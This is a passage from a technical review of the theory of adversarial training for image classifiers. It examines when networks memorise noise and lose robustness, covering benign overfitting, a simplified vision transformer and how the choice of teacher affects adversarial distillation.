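The simulation set ε to 10, equal to α, although the theorem requires a smaller radius. At ε = 10, the attacker can erase the signal from both classes, leaving only noise unrelated to the label. No classifier could then have more than 50% robust test accuracy, so the low result doesn't show that training missed a robust solution.

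The 17.5% accuracy also indicates that the PGD test attack changed the noise patches. If it had only erased the signal, accuracy would have been about 50%. The training results are more informative because they show that the network could fit perturbed examples without learning anything that made it robust on new ones.

### Why this doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem

Li and Li's 2024 paper proves that adversarial training learns robust features, but its attack leaves much more of the strong feature intact. In that paper, ε is far below α, and the proof relies on at least a constant fraction of the strong feature surviving. In its simulation, the attack reduces the feature from 2 to 0.8, which leaves 6.4% of the cubed term. With α = 10 and ε = 9.9, only one millionth of the cubed term remains.

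In the 2024 model, the attack erases the weak features that would otherwise dominate training, while in the 2025 model it nearly erases the signal and leaves the noise intact. In both cases, the network fits the perturbed examples using whatever the attack leaves usable.

The 2025 growth equations suggest that one data model can produce either outcome. A quantity that grows by k times its square at each step takes about 1/k divided by its starting value to become large. Once the clean loss is small, the signal projection starts from about 1/α and the noise projection from about σ₀σ√d. Comparing their growth rates, the signal should fit the perturbed examples first if N is well above

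N* = ασ₀ · (σ√d / (α − ε))³

The table gives this threshold for the simulation's α, σ, d and σ₀ = 0.01.

| Perturbation radius ε | Signal left after the attack | Approximate threshold N* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 13 |
| 9 | 1 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0 | No amount of data is enough |

This rough calculation from the growth equations omits constants and logarithmic factors and assumes that the attacker changes only the signal. Li and Li do not prove the result, but it suggests that the network memorises because the radius is large for the amount of data available. This fits the finding of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need many more examples.

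The calculation also raises a doubt about whether the theorem holds, as stated, for any N polynomial in d. The proof bounds the sum, over all training steps, of the error on perturbed examples. This error stays near one half for about N/(ησ₀(σ√d)³) steps before the network learns the noise, so the bound seems to require N to be at most about (σ√d)³. With far more data, the network might learn the signal.

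### Attacks that also change the noise

In Theorem 5.9, Li and Li claim low robust training error, which they define over every perturbation within the radius. But their proof covers only attacks on the signal. Under the theorem's assumptions, an attacker who can also change the noise patches can make the trained network misclassify its training examples.

Suppose the signal patch has length 10, the single noise patch ξ has length 2, and ε = 9.9. The attacker can replace ξ with −3.95ξ, because this changes the input by 4.95 × 2 = 9.9. The noise contribution goes from Vᵢ to about −62Vᵢ. If Vᵢ and α³U are both 1, the margin falls from 2 to about −61. In the theorem, the signal keeps getting longer relative to the noise as d grows, so this attack eventually works on every training example. In the simulation, the noise patches are about as long as the signal, so an attacker can erase a noise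 patch but not reverse it.

A network that had learned only the signal would also fail under some perturbations. With the same radius, the attacker can subtract 7u from both patches of a positive example, leaving 3u in the signal patch. The total change has length √(7² + 7²), or about 9.9. Because every filter applies to both patches, the output is proportional to 3³ − 7³, which is negative, so the network chooses the wrong class.

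Whether any robust classifier exists at this radius depends on where the signal appears. Li and Li state that the classes are well separated because ε is less than α. That is true if the signal is always in the same patch, since inputs from opposite classes are then at least 2α apart. But if the signal's position varies, a positive and a negative input with signals in different patches can be only about 1.41α apart. That is less than 2ε, so the attacker can move both inputs to the same point.

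The theorem is therefore best read as a result about an attacker who can only weaken the signal. A robust classifier exists against that attacker, because the remaining signal still points in the right direction. Training fits the noise instead because it learns the noise faster than the weakened signal.

### How close real attacks come to the signal strength

If the signal is always in the same patch, the closest inputs from opposite classes are 2α apart. Half the smallest distance between classes can therefore serve as a crude estimate of α in real datasets. The table applies this estimate to the distances Yang and colleagues measured between training images, and adds the radius of 0.3 that many MNIST experiments use. The last column gives the fraction of the cubed signal that would remain.

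| Dataset | Radius ε | ε as a share of estimated α | Cubed signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 27% | 39% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 81% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 29% | 35% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 66% | 4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 6% | 84% |

The theorem requires a share above 90% when d = 100 and above 99% when d = 10,000. None of these datasets reaches that level, and CIFAR-10 falls far short. Yet Rice and colleagues observed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 at this radius. On this estimate, real networks overfit at radii where the theorem doesn't apply.

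But the estimate may be much too high. The distance between two photographs includes differences in background, lighting and position that are unrelated to the class, so the features a network can use may be far weaker than half that distance. Yang and colleagues also measured distances in the max norm, while the proof of high robust test error uses the Euclidean norm.

Other work also suggests that class distances are a poor guide to feature strength. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are well separated, an example can be closer to another class than to the rest of its own. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) studies random corruptions instead of attacks. Compared with the value suggested by class separation, the training radius that gave the best overall accuracy was less than a fifth as large on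 CIFAR-10 and about twice as large on two-dimensional data.

Given the measured distances, we can't assume from the standard radii alone that the theorem's regime is realistic, though it may still be.

### How large a network needs to be to memorise robustly

Li and Li also ask how many parameters a network needs to combine low clean test error with robust memorisation. Their argument assumes that the classes are well separated and that a network of moderate size already classifies clean inputs accurately but not robustly. It doesn't use patches or gradient descent.

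The construction draws a ball of radius ε around each training example. The classifier outputs that example's label inside the ball and follows the original clean classifier outside all the balls. Since the classes are more than 2ε apart, balls with different labels never overlap, so robust training error is zero. A new clean input is either outside all the balls or inside one with the right label, so clean test error doesn't increase. Robust test error stays high if most new inputs are far from the training examples, because the new classifier is as fragile there as the original.

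A ReLU network can approximate this classifier with about N × D parameters, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of input coordinates. To check whether an input is inside one ball, the network sums the squared differences across all D coordinates. The number of parameters needed to approximate each square grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. Two more neurons can convert the distance into an output that falls continuously from 1 inside the ball to 0 farther away. The network repeats this check for each of the N examples. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 coordinates, N × D is about 154 million.

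*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result by Bubeck and Sellke on networks that are smooth everywhere, meaning that their output changes only slowly with the input. Under certain conditions on the data, such a network needs many more than N × D parameters to fit the training set. The ball construction doesn't have to be smooth everywhere, because its output can change sharply outside the balls.

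Li and Li prove that robustness on new inputs can require exponentially many parameters. Their hard case is built around the plane where the last coordinate equals one half. They place exponentially many points along the plane, more than 2ε apart, and label each one by whether it sits slightly above or below. Classifying clean inputs requires only the last coordinate, but an attacker can push any point across the plane. A robust classifier must therefore identify each point by its other coordinates and store which side it was on.

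The sides are arbitrary, so a family of networks that works for every arrangement must be able to represent exponentially many arbitrary labels. ReLU networks of a given size can label only a limited number of points in every possible way. Li and Li use this limit to show that the networks need a number of parameters exponential in D.

Even with an unlimited network, robust generalisation in this hard case would also take exponentially many training examples, because each example gives the label of only one point. Photographs are different because similar images usually share a label, and a network can learn from those similarities.

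Li and Li's experiments with different network sizes support the memorisation part of the argument. They trained networks with PGD at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the three smallest networks always predicted the same digit, so their robust training accuracy was 11.7%. Standard training could still teach these networks to classify clean images accurately. Networks 12 and 16 times the original size reached robust training accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5%. On CIFAR-10, robust training accuracy rose from 64.2% for the narrowest network to 79.8%, 97.4% and 99.6% at two, five and ten times the width.

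Fitting perturbed examples thus takes more capacity than fitting clean ones. The gap between robust training and test accuracy stayed large when the networks first became able to fit the training set, then gradually narrowed as they grew further. This narrowing is encouraging for robust generalisation, but an exponential lower bound for artificial worst cases does not explain it.

Li and Li also looked for something like the memorised balls in trained networks by measuring how sharply the loss changed within various distances of the training images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss was fairly flat within the training radius but rose steeply outside it. As training on CIFAR-10 continued, the loss became flatter around training images and steeper around test images, even within the training radius.

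We would expect this pattern if the network becomes robust only near its training examples. We can't tell from it whether the network does this by memorising noise, as in the patch model, or by fitting real but unusual features of individual photographs.

Li and Li also prove an upper bound on the gap between robust training loss and robust test loss that depends on how steep the loss is around unseen inputs. The bound includes a factor of N^(−1/(D+2)), which is about 0.996 for CIFAR-10. Doubling the training set would barely change that factor, so almost any improvement in the bound has to come from a flatter loss around unseen images.

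## Fitting the noise and still generalising: benign overfitting

Memorising noise does not always ruin a classifier. In benign overfitting, a model fits its training data almost perfectly, noise included, and its test error still stays low. Several theorems prove that adversarially trained models can do this with low robust test error as well as low clean test error. (The network in Li and Li's memorisation theorem keeps only its clean test error low. An earlier version of their paper, *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), describes this as a weak version of benign overfitting.)

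The noise can be in the inputs or in the labels. If some training labels are wrong, a model that fits all of them must have memorised something, because no class feature predicts a wrong label. If every label is right, a model may fit the training set using the class feature alone, so low training loss isn't evidence of memorisation. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, reserve the term "benign overfitting" for the harder case, where no model of the kind they consider can reach near-zero test error.

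### Linear classifiers with some wrong labels

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved the earliest of these results in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*. In their model, an input of class y is yμ plus noise, where μ has length α and the noise has independent coordinates of size about 1. A fraction ν of the labels is wrong in both the training and test data. They train a linear classifier by gradient descent on worst-case inputs.

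For ℓ₂ attacks, the main conditions are:

- d is at least a large constant times both Nα² and N² log N.
- ν is below a small constant.
- ε is below a constant, and some linear classifier gets every perturbed training example right.
- α² is much larger than both log N and εα.

With high probability, training for long enough then gives

robust test error ≤ ν + exp( −C₁ · [ (α² − 4εα)/((C₂ + ε)√d) − ε ]² )

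where C₁ and C₂ are constants. No classifier can do much better than ν, because that share of the test labels is wrong. The second term vanishes in high dimension if α grows faster than d^(1/4).

A small example shows why fitting the wrong labels does so little harm. It has 50 training examples in 10,000 dimensions, with α = 12 and five wrong labels. The first gradient step from zero gives weights proportional to the sum of all the examples, each multiplied by its label. The class feature enters this sum 45 times with the right sign and five times with the wrong one, for a total of 40μ. It therefore contributes 40 × 12² = 5,760 to a training example's margin if the label is right and −5,760 if the label is wrong. The example's own noise adds its squared length, about 10,000, either way. The margins are about 15,760 for right labels and 4,240 for wrong ones. Both are positive, so the classifier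 fits all 50 labels.

On a new input, the feature still contributes 5,760, while the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 855. An ℓ₂ attack with ε = 1 reduces the margin by about 855. The average margin is then still 5.7 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier almost always predicts the true class.

Sanyal and colleagues proved that fitting wrong labels destroys robustness when the attacker can move any input to a mislabelled training example. In this setting, a new input is typically at a distance of about 141 from every training example, so an attacker who can move it by at most ε = 1 can't get it near one.

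The proof must also rule out harm from the wrong labels later in training. Chen and colleagues show that the loss on the worst-fitted example always stays within a constant factor of the loss on the best-fitted one, so the wrong labels never dominate the gradient. The direction of the weights eventually converges to the one with the largest worst-case margin.

A max-norm attack can remove up to √d times as much margin as a Euclidean attack of the same radius, so in 10,000 dimensions the tolerable max-norm radius may be a hundred times smaller.

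Chen and colleagues tested the theorem with 50 training examples, 10% wrong labels and 1,000 training steps, and averaged the results over ten runs. Training error reached zero every time. When α was d^0.3 or d^0.4, clean and robust test error both fell towards 10% as d grew. When α was d^0.2, below the required growth rate, both errors fell at first and then rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that overfitting can become harmful when the data violate their assumptions.

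The bound probably greatly overestimates how long training needs to take. After t steps, it subtracts a further term of order α log N / log t inside the square brackets. In the example above, if the constant in that term is 1, the term falls to 1 only after about 10²⁰ steps, but the simulations did well after 1,000.

Wang and colleagues also object that Chen and colleagues never show that robust training error becomes small. This gap looks easy to close. The weights converge to a direction that classifies every perturbed training example correctly, so robust training error should eventually reach zero.

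### Two-layer networks

Wang and colleagues extended the result to networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_s a_s h(⟨w_s, x⟩)

where m is the number of neurons. Half of the output weights a_s are +1 and half are −1, and training changes only the w_s. The activation h can be ReLU, leaky ReLU or a smoothed version. The data are again a two-class mixture with a small share ν of wrong labels, and the errors may be correlated with one another.

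Wang and colleagues assume that the dimension is at least a large constant times both Nα² and N²(log N + ε²), where the perturbation radius ε may be as large as α. They prove that robust training loss goes to zero and clean test error ends up close to ν. Robust test error also ends up close to ν, but only if ε is small enough. A network can therefore fit all its perturbed training examples at a radius too large for the theorem to guarantee robustness on new inputs.

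The proof depends on how training starts. The initial weights are tiny, and the neurons come in pairs whose outputs cancel, so the network outputs zero for every input. No perturbation can change the loss at that point, and Wang and colleagues leave the examples unperturbed for the first step. That step's update is much larger than the initial weights and moves the neurons' weights towards label-weighted sums of the training examples, much as in the linear case.

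### A simplified vision transformer

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different network, the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention to set how much weight each patch gets. The network computes a score for each pair of patches, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two patches, a score difference of 0.1 gives weights of about 52% and 48%, while a difference of 5 gives 99.3% and 0.7%.

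The simplified model has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. Each input has M patches. One patch carries the class signal, which has length α and points in one direction for positive examples and in an orthogonal direction for negative ones. The other patches contain Gaussian noise of level σ, orthogonal to both signals. The attacker may change each patch by up to ε in the ℓ₂ norm.

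The training labels contain no errors. A network that used only the signal patch would fit the whole training set, so this is "overfitting" in a much weaker sense than in the theorems on linear classifiers and two-layer networks.

The conditions on the signal differ in the same way. When the noise has size about 1 per coordinate, requiring d to be much larger than Nα² means N·SNR² must be small, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues need this because a stronger signal would stop the model from fitting the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues instead need N·SNR² to be large, so that the network learns the signal faster than the noise.

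The theorem also requires a very high dimension, small initial weights and a small learning rate. Under these conditions, the outcome depends on the radius. In the table, d_h is the number of dimensions in which attention compares patches.

| Perturbation radius ε | What attention does | Required N·SNR² | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about α/log d_h | Focuses on the signal patch | At least a constant | Shortest |
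| From there to a constant times α | Stays nearly uniform | At least about 1/(target training loss) | About M times longer |
| α or more | No classifier has robust test error below 25% | – | – |

At small perturbation radii, adversarial training resembles standard training. As the network starts to use the signal, the gradient increases the attention on the signal patch, so the network learns the signal faster. Zhang and colleagues prove that perturbing the input changes each attention weight by a factor of at most about 1.36, so the attacker can't redirect attention.

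At moderate radii this feedback never starts. The initial weights are tiny, so all the scores start near zero and every patch gets an attention weight close to 1/M. Training would have to raise the signal patch's score above the others to favour it, but the attacker can alter both the signal and the noise patches, and the resulting updates to their scores roughly cancel. Attention stays within a vanishing distance of 1/M throughout training, so the transformer behaves like a linear model that averages its patches.

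The logarithm in the threshold probably comes from softmax. If scores must reach about log d_h before attention focuses, then changing the signal by a fraction 1/log d_h shifts a score by about 1, which is enough to change the attention weights substantially.

### How the error bound shrinks with the radius

In both the small and moderate regimes, the theorem gives

clean test error ≤ exp( −C · d · SNR² )

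robust test error ≤ exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − ε/α)² )

Since SNR is α/(σ√d), the second exponent equals −C(α − ε)²/σ², so it depends on how much signal the attack leaves relative to the noise in one coordinate. The table shows how the bound weakens for C·d·SNR² = 20.

| ε/α | Share of the exponent left | Bound on robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0000002% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.000009% |
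| 0.25 | 56% | 0.0013% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.67% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 82% |

The last two rows only illustrate the formula, because the theorem can't hold at such large radii. The two class signals are orthogonal, so they are 1.41α apart. Once ε reaches 0.71α, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and every classifier then has a robust test error of at least 50%. This limit is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues prove at ε = α.

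Uniform attention lowers the limit further, because only one patch carries the signal but the attacker can push all M patches towards the wrong class. The best linear score gets 0.71α from the signal patch, and the attack removes up to Mε. The network therefore fails once ε exceeds 0.71α/M, which is 0.35α with two patches and 0.044α with sixteen. The theorem treats M as a constant, so its upper limit of "a constant times α" can include the factor of 1/M without showing it.

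### Experiments with the transformer

Zhang and colleagues trained the two-patch version on 25 artificial examples, with an SNR of 16 and d_h = 512, at three radii. At ε = 0.02α, attention focused almost entirely on the signal patch and training loss fell fastest. At 0.1α, loss still fell to zero, but attention stayed spread out. At 0.5α, loss did not fall.

Zhang and colleagues connect this last failure to their result for ε ≥ α, but the radius was only 0.5α. The limit of 0.35α for uniform attention over two patches explains the failure better.

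A larger set of runs used 16 patches of 1,024 numbers and a radius of 0.05α, with N varied from 2 to 22 and SNR from 0.16 to 16. Robust test accuracy changed from low to high roughly where N·SNR² crossed a constant, as the theorem predicts. If that boundary holds, training on 2 examples requires an SNR about 3.3 times as high as training on 22. Uniform attention would fail at this radius with 16 patches, so the accurate networks had probably learned to focus their attention.

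Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments on real images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs from many classes). They scaled each image to length 5 and added Gaussian noise to set the SNR. Clean and robust accuracy again rose with both N and SNR, under several kinds of attack. The pattern also appeared when they trained only the last layer's attention matrices in a full-size pretrained vision transformer.

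This is weak support for the theory, because almost any account of learning predicts that more data and less noise will help. The scaling also counts the whole image as signal, including the background. The results give accuracy only at the end of training, so they don't show whether robust accuracy had been higher earlier, as it was in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

### When fitting label noise destroys robustness

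Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, reach the opposite conclusion for linear regression. Each training label is the true value plus a random error with standard deviation s. Standard training finds the shortest weight vector w that fits every label exactly. If R is the average squared error on clean inputs, measured against the true values, then under ℓ₂ attack

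R + ε²‖w‖² ≤ average worst-case squared error ≤ 2(R + ε²‖w‖²)

Robustness therefore depends on the length of w. Hao and Zhang prove that as N grows, R goes to zero but ‖w‖ goes to infinity, under conditions that make overfitting benign for clean inputs. The length grows without bound even though the true weights have a fixed length and the target function is therefore robust.

The cost of fitting label errors can be estimated directly. Suppose the inputs vary a little in a great many weak directions, with total variance T. Each example then has a nearly unique component of squared length T, which the model can use to fit that example's error. Correcting a prediction by s takes a weight component of squared length s²/T, so fitting all N errors takes about

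‖w‖² ≈ N s²/T

With N = 1,000, s = 1 and T = 10, this is 100. An attacker can deliberately line up a perturbation with the weights, so an attack with ε = 0.1 adds about 1 to the squared error, as much as the variance of the label errors. If the input variance is spread over 100,000 directions, the same weights add only about 0.01 to the squared error on clean inputs, because a random input rarely lines up with them.

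The harm disappears when there are no label errors, because the shortest weight vector that fits the data is then a projection of the true weight vector and can't be longer than it.

Hao and Zhang studied standard training and also ridge regression, which they regard as a variant of adversarial training. They prove that if the variances and the true weights both decay slowly enough across directions, then with any ridge penalty, either the error under attack diverges or the clean error grows without bound relative to the clean error without the penalty. In the second case, the clean error can still go to zero, but more slowly than it would without the penalty.

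They extend the divergence result to very wide networks using the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which the weights change so little during training that the network acts like a linear model on fixed features. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, object that the assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the network to a linear model. Their own analysis allows a much broader class of smooth functions, but keeps the input dimension fixed as N grows.

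Hou and colleagues show that standard training with early stopping achieves the best possible rate of error under attack. If training continues for more than about N^(1 + 6/d) units of time, the error is at least a constant times

s² log(N ε^d)

and grows without limit if N ε^d does. This quantity is roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach of a typical input. The network nearly passes through every noisy label, so the attacker can move the input to whichever nearby example has the largest error. Among 100 nearby examples with Gaussian errors, the largest is typically about 2.5s. Among 10,000, it is about 3.9s. More data therefore makes the fully trained network less robust.

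Hou and colleagues also analyse a kernel with narrow spikes. It fits every noisy label, and its clean error still goes to zero because random inputs rarely hit the spikes. An attacker can find them, however, so the error under attack diverges.

These results concern standard training. For adversarial training, Fu and Wang's *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2025), cited by Hou and colleagues, uses the neural tangent kernel to show that training for too long eventually reduces robustness. Wang and colleagues also describe training in the neural tangent kernel regime, where features stay fixed, as at odds with robustness, and they chose tiny initial weights partly to avoid it. But fixed features can't fully explain the loss of robustness, because the linear classifier of Chen and colleagues also has fixed features and overfits benignly.

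### What separates the two groups

The most important difference is how much noise is unique to each training example, relative to the label errors and the size of the attacker's perturbations. In the linear example with 50 inputs, each input's noise has a squared length of 10,000, so fitting five wrong labels, each off by 2, takes a weight component with a squared length of only about 5 × 4/10,000 = 0.002. In the regression example, the required weight component has a squared length of 100, because there are a thousand errors to fit and each training example's unique component has a squared length of only 10.

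Chen and colleagues ensure that fitting label errors does little harm by assuming noise of constant size in every coordinate and a dimension well above N². Wang and colleagues make the same assumptions. Hao and Zhang assume that the variance of the label errors is much larger than T/N, which makes fitting them harmful. They note that their result is consistent with that of Chen and colleagues, whose label noise is low by this standard. In the setting of Hou and colleagues, examples get closer together as N grows, so an attack on one example can reach the label errors of others. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem because their labels have no errors.

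Photographs don't clearly belong to either group. For CIFAR-10, a dimension above N² would mean more than 2.5 billion coordinates, far more than its images have. In the analysis by Hou and colleagues, an attacker can move an example onto one with a different label, but CIFAR-10's classes are too well separated for that. The robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't contradict the benign results, and the theorems of Hou and colleagues don't explain it.

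## Training examples that a network cannot learn robustly

In the patch models so far, every training example carries a class feature that the network can learn. Lee and Chung (2026) drop this assumption in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They prove that adversarial training generalises robustly if the network can use every example's feature, but that a handful of examples whose feature it cannot use are enough to make the network memorise noise and lose its robustness.

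### Images that sixty networks misclassify

Lee and Chung first looked for such examples in CIFAR-10. They trained 60 networks for each of four architectures, using ten random seeds for each of six training methods: PGD training, TRADES, and adversarial distillation from each of four teachers. In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on perturbed images to match the probabilities predicted by a teacher network that is already robust.

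Each of the 60 networks was saved at the epoch with its highest robust test accuracy, before it overfitted, and the training images were attacked with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. An image counts as unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it under this attack, and as learnable if all 60 classified it correctly.

| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Share of the 50,000 | Learnable images | Neither |
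|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 (smallest) | 8,979 | 18.0% | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% | 19,610 | 28,693 |
| WideResNet-34-10 (largest) | 1,559 | 3.1% | 16,397 | 32,044 |

Larger networks leave fewer images unlearned, so Lee and Chung conclude that these images aren't simply corrupted and that small networks lack the capacity to represent the images' robust features. They may be right, but these are training images, so a larger network might also classify more of them correctly by memorising them before its robustness peaks. The largest architecture also has the fewest learnable images, and its 60 networks disagree about most of the training set.

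Unlearnability also depends on the attack. For ResNet-18, the number of unlearnable images was 38 at a radius of 2/255, 642 at 4/255, 2,518 at 6/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have unlearnable images too. (The CIFAR-100 counts for WideResNet-34-10 are identical to the CIFAR-10 counts, which is probably a copying error.)

### One feature the network can use and one it can't

In Lee and Chung's data model, each input has P patches of d numbers. One patch, in a random position, carries the class feature, and the others carry Gaussian noise of level σ. The feature patch is αyu in a learnable example and αyv in an unlearnable one, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors and the noise is orthogonal to both.

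The two features are equally strong and equally robust, but the network can use only one of them because Lee and Chung force every filter to stay orthogonal to v throughout training. The network sums cubed filter responses, as in Li and Li's 2025 model. Lee and Chung therefore assume that some examples are unlearnable and work out the consequences, but they do not derive why a network would fail to learn them.

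During training, the attacker changes only the signal patch, reducing its strength from α to α − ε. With U for what the network has learned of u, and Vᵢ for what it has learned of the noise in example i, the margins under attack are

learnable example: (α − ε)³U + Vᵢ

unlearnable example: Vᵢ

The training loss uses only perturbed examples, as in ordinary PGD training, and the attack leaves most of the signal intact. Li and Li's three-stage proof required some clean examples in the loss and an attack that nearly erased the signal.

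### Why a few unlearnable examples are enough

By Theorem 4.7, the network learns u whether or not the training set contains unlearnable examples. If there are none, its responses to noise stay about as small as at random initialisation, and its robust test error tends to zero as d grows. If there are a few, it memorises the noise of at least one of them, and its robust test error is at least one half minus a term that tends to zero.

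The network learns the signal first, as in Li and Li's 2025 model. The learnable examples then have little loss left, so they barely change the weights. If the training set contains only such examples, nothing drives the network's responses to noise to grow.

An unlearnable example still has a margin near zero and a loss of about 0.69. Gradient descent can reduce this loss only through the noise patches. Memorising the noise takes longer than learning the signal by a factor of about N times the cube of the signal-to-noise ratio, which is about 390 in Lee and Chung's simulation.

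Between these two times, the network has learned the signal and hardly any noise. When every example is learnable, a network in this state has low robust test error. This suggests that robust test error in the model falls and later rises, as Rice and colleagues observed, although the theorem covers only the end of training.

On a new input, the attacker may change every coordinate of every patch by up to ε, and can exploit the noise that the network memorised. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 0.1, α = 10 and ε = 1, and one filter has a response of 1 to a memorised noise patch. If the attacker moves each coordinate of some patch by 1 in the direction that lowers this filter's response, the response changes by about −8, which contributes about −500 to the margin after cubing. A signal that contributed 10 to the clean margin contributes about 7 under attack, so the network chooses the wrong class.

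Without an attacker, the memorised noise does little harm, because a new noise patch is almost orthogonal to it. Real networks show a similar pattern. In Lee and Chung's PGD training runs on ResNet-18, 10.2% of CIFAR-10 test images were robustly correct at the best epoch but not at the last, while 3.3% were robustly correct at the last but not at the best. The final network still classified more than 95% of the first group correctly without perturbation.

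### How far the theorem is from practice

The theorem allows only a very small number of unlearnable examples, between a large constant C and (log d)/C, and requires d to be well above N². CIFAR-10 has N = 50,000 training images, so if d were equal to N², log d would be about 22, and the limit would be about 22 examples even if C were 1. ResNet-18 has 5,217 unlearnable images, over 200 times as many.

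The proof doesn't cover so many unlearnable examples, but each one must do far less damage in real networks than in the theorem's model. In the theorem, a handful raise robust test error from near zero to at least 50%. On CIFAR-10, with thousands of unlearnable images, robust test error rises by a net 7 percentage points or so late in training. At a radius of 2/255, 38 unlearnable images remain, which is more than the theorem needs, yet robust overfitting is mild.

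The attack radius partly explains why the damage is so severe in the theorem. Lee and Chung summarise their condition as σ < ε < α, but the full condition is stricter:

C · σ · m · √P · log(…) ≤ ε < α/C

where m is the number of filters and the logarithm depends on the size of the problem. (The radius must also be small enough that the attacker can't exploit the random initial weights.) The upper limit protects the signal. A network that had learned only u could otherwise fail if the attacker inserted the opposite class's feature into every patch, which was a problem in both of Li and Li's models. With four patches, the network withstands that attack as long as ε is below about 0.41α.

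The lower limit on ε makes the memorised noise dangerous, because the attacker can change a filter's response to it by about 0.8ε/σ. Pixels in photographs vary from image to image by much more than 8/255, so if that variation counts as noise, photographs don't meet this condition. Lee and Chung's simulation doesn't meet it either. With σ = 0.4, 80 filters and four patches, ε would have to exceed 64 even if C and the logarithm were set to 1, but the simulation uses a radius of 0.5 and a signal strength of 5.

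The theorem covers test error only on learnable examples. Lee and Chung explain that the network has no label information for the other examples, so its robust error on them is trivially high. But real test sets also contain hard images. In their PGD runs, 52.1% of test images were misclassified under attack at both the best and the last epoch, many more than the network got wrong only after overfitting. The theorem's result of near-zero robust error does not apply to most of these 52.1%.

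The model also doesn't fit well with CIFAR-10, where the number of unlearnable examples rose steeply with the radius. In the model, the network can't use v at any radius, so that number should stay fixed. A simpler explanation is that many images have only weak features, which a large enough attack erases.

### Teachers that are unsure

Lee and Chung's main aim was to explain why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. In their model, the answer depends on what the teacher predicts for unlearnable examples. If the teacher's output for an example is f_T and the student's output under attack is f, the student's loss is

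s(y f_T) · log(1 + e^(−yf)) + s(−y f_T) · log(1 + e^(yf))

where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns an output into a probability. The first term rewards agreement with the label, and the second rewards disagreement.

A teacher that can't use v either has f_T = 0 on an unlearnable example, so it gives each class a probability of one half. The loss is then lowest at f = 0, where the student already is, and if the student drifts away from zero, the gradient pushes it back. By Theorem 4.8, the student's noise responses stay small and its robust test error on learnable examples tends to zero. This guarantee holds for a limited number of steps, but with the simulation's settings that is roughly 50 times as many as ordinary adversarial training takes to memorise, ignoring constants and logarithms.

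A teacher that does use v is confident about the same example. With f_T = 10y, as in the simulation, it gives the correct class a probability of 99.995%. This is almost the same as a one-hot label, so the student memorises noise just as it would without a teacher, because it cannot reach that confidence any other way. The confident teacher is the more robust of the two, because it recognises both features.

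Lee and Chung tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student and four published teachers. They measured each teacher's uncertainty by its average entropy on unlearnable images under attack. With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for equal probabilities. The teachers' robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack.

| Teacher's architecture | Teacher's robust accuracy | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student's robust accuracy |
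|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 1.906 | 55.47% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 1.582 | 53.48% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 0.872 | 44.39% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 0.198 | 41.85% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. At 2/255, where hardly any images are unlearnable, all four students were within 2 points of one another and their ranking no longer followed entropy. Across 19 teachers, entropy on the unlearnable images correlated strongly with the student's robust accuracy, but the teacher's own robust accuracy did not help in choosing a teacher.

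The choice of teacher mattered more than the distillation method. Lee and Chung tried five distillation methods with a confident teacher (entropy 0.059) and an uncertain one (entropy 1.882). The table gives the averages over the five methods.

| Measure | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Final clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Final robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 40.68% | 50.59% |
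| Late decline in robust accuracy | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |
| Gap between robust training and test accuracy | 53.20 points | 28.13 points |

The gap is smaller with the uncertain teacher partly because the network fits the training data less closely. Robust training accuracy is about 96% with the confident teacher and 83% with the uncertain one, calculated by adding the gap to the robust test accuracy under PGD.

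In a more controlled experiment, Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets from learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy fell as the unlearnable share rose under PGD training and under a confident teacher, but stayed stable under an uncertain teacher, even at 20%. The simulation showed the same pattern, but its test set followed the training distribution, so some accuracy was automatically lost on unlearnable test examples. The comparison between teachers is fairer because all the students were evaluated on the same test set.

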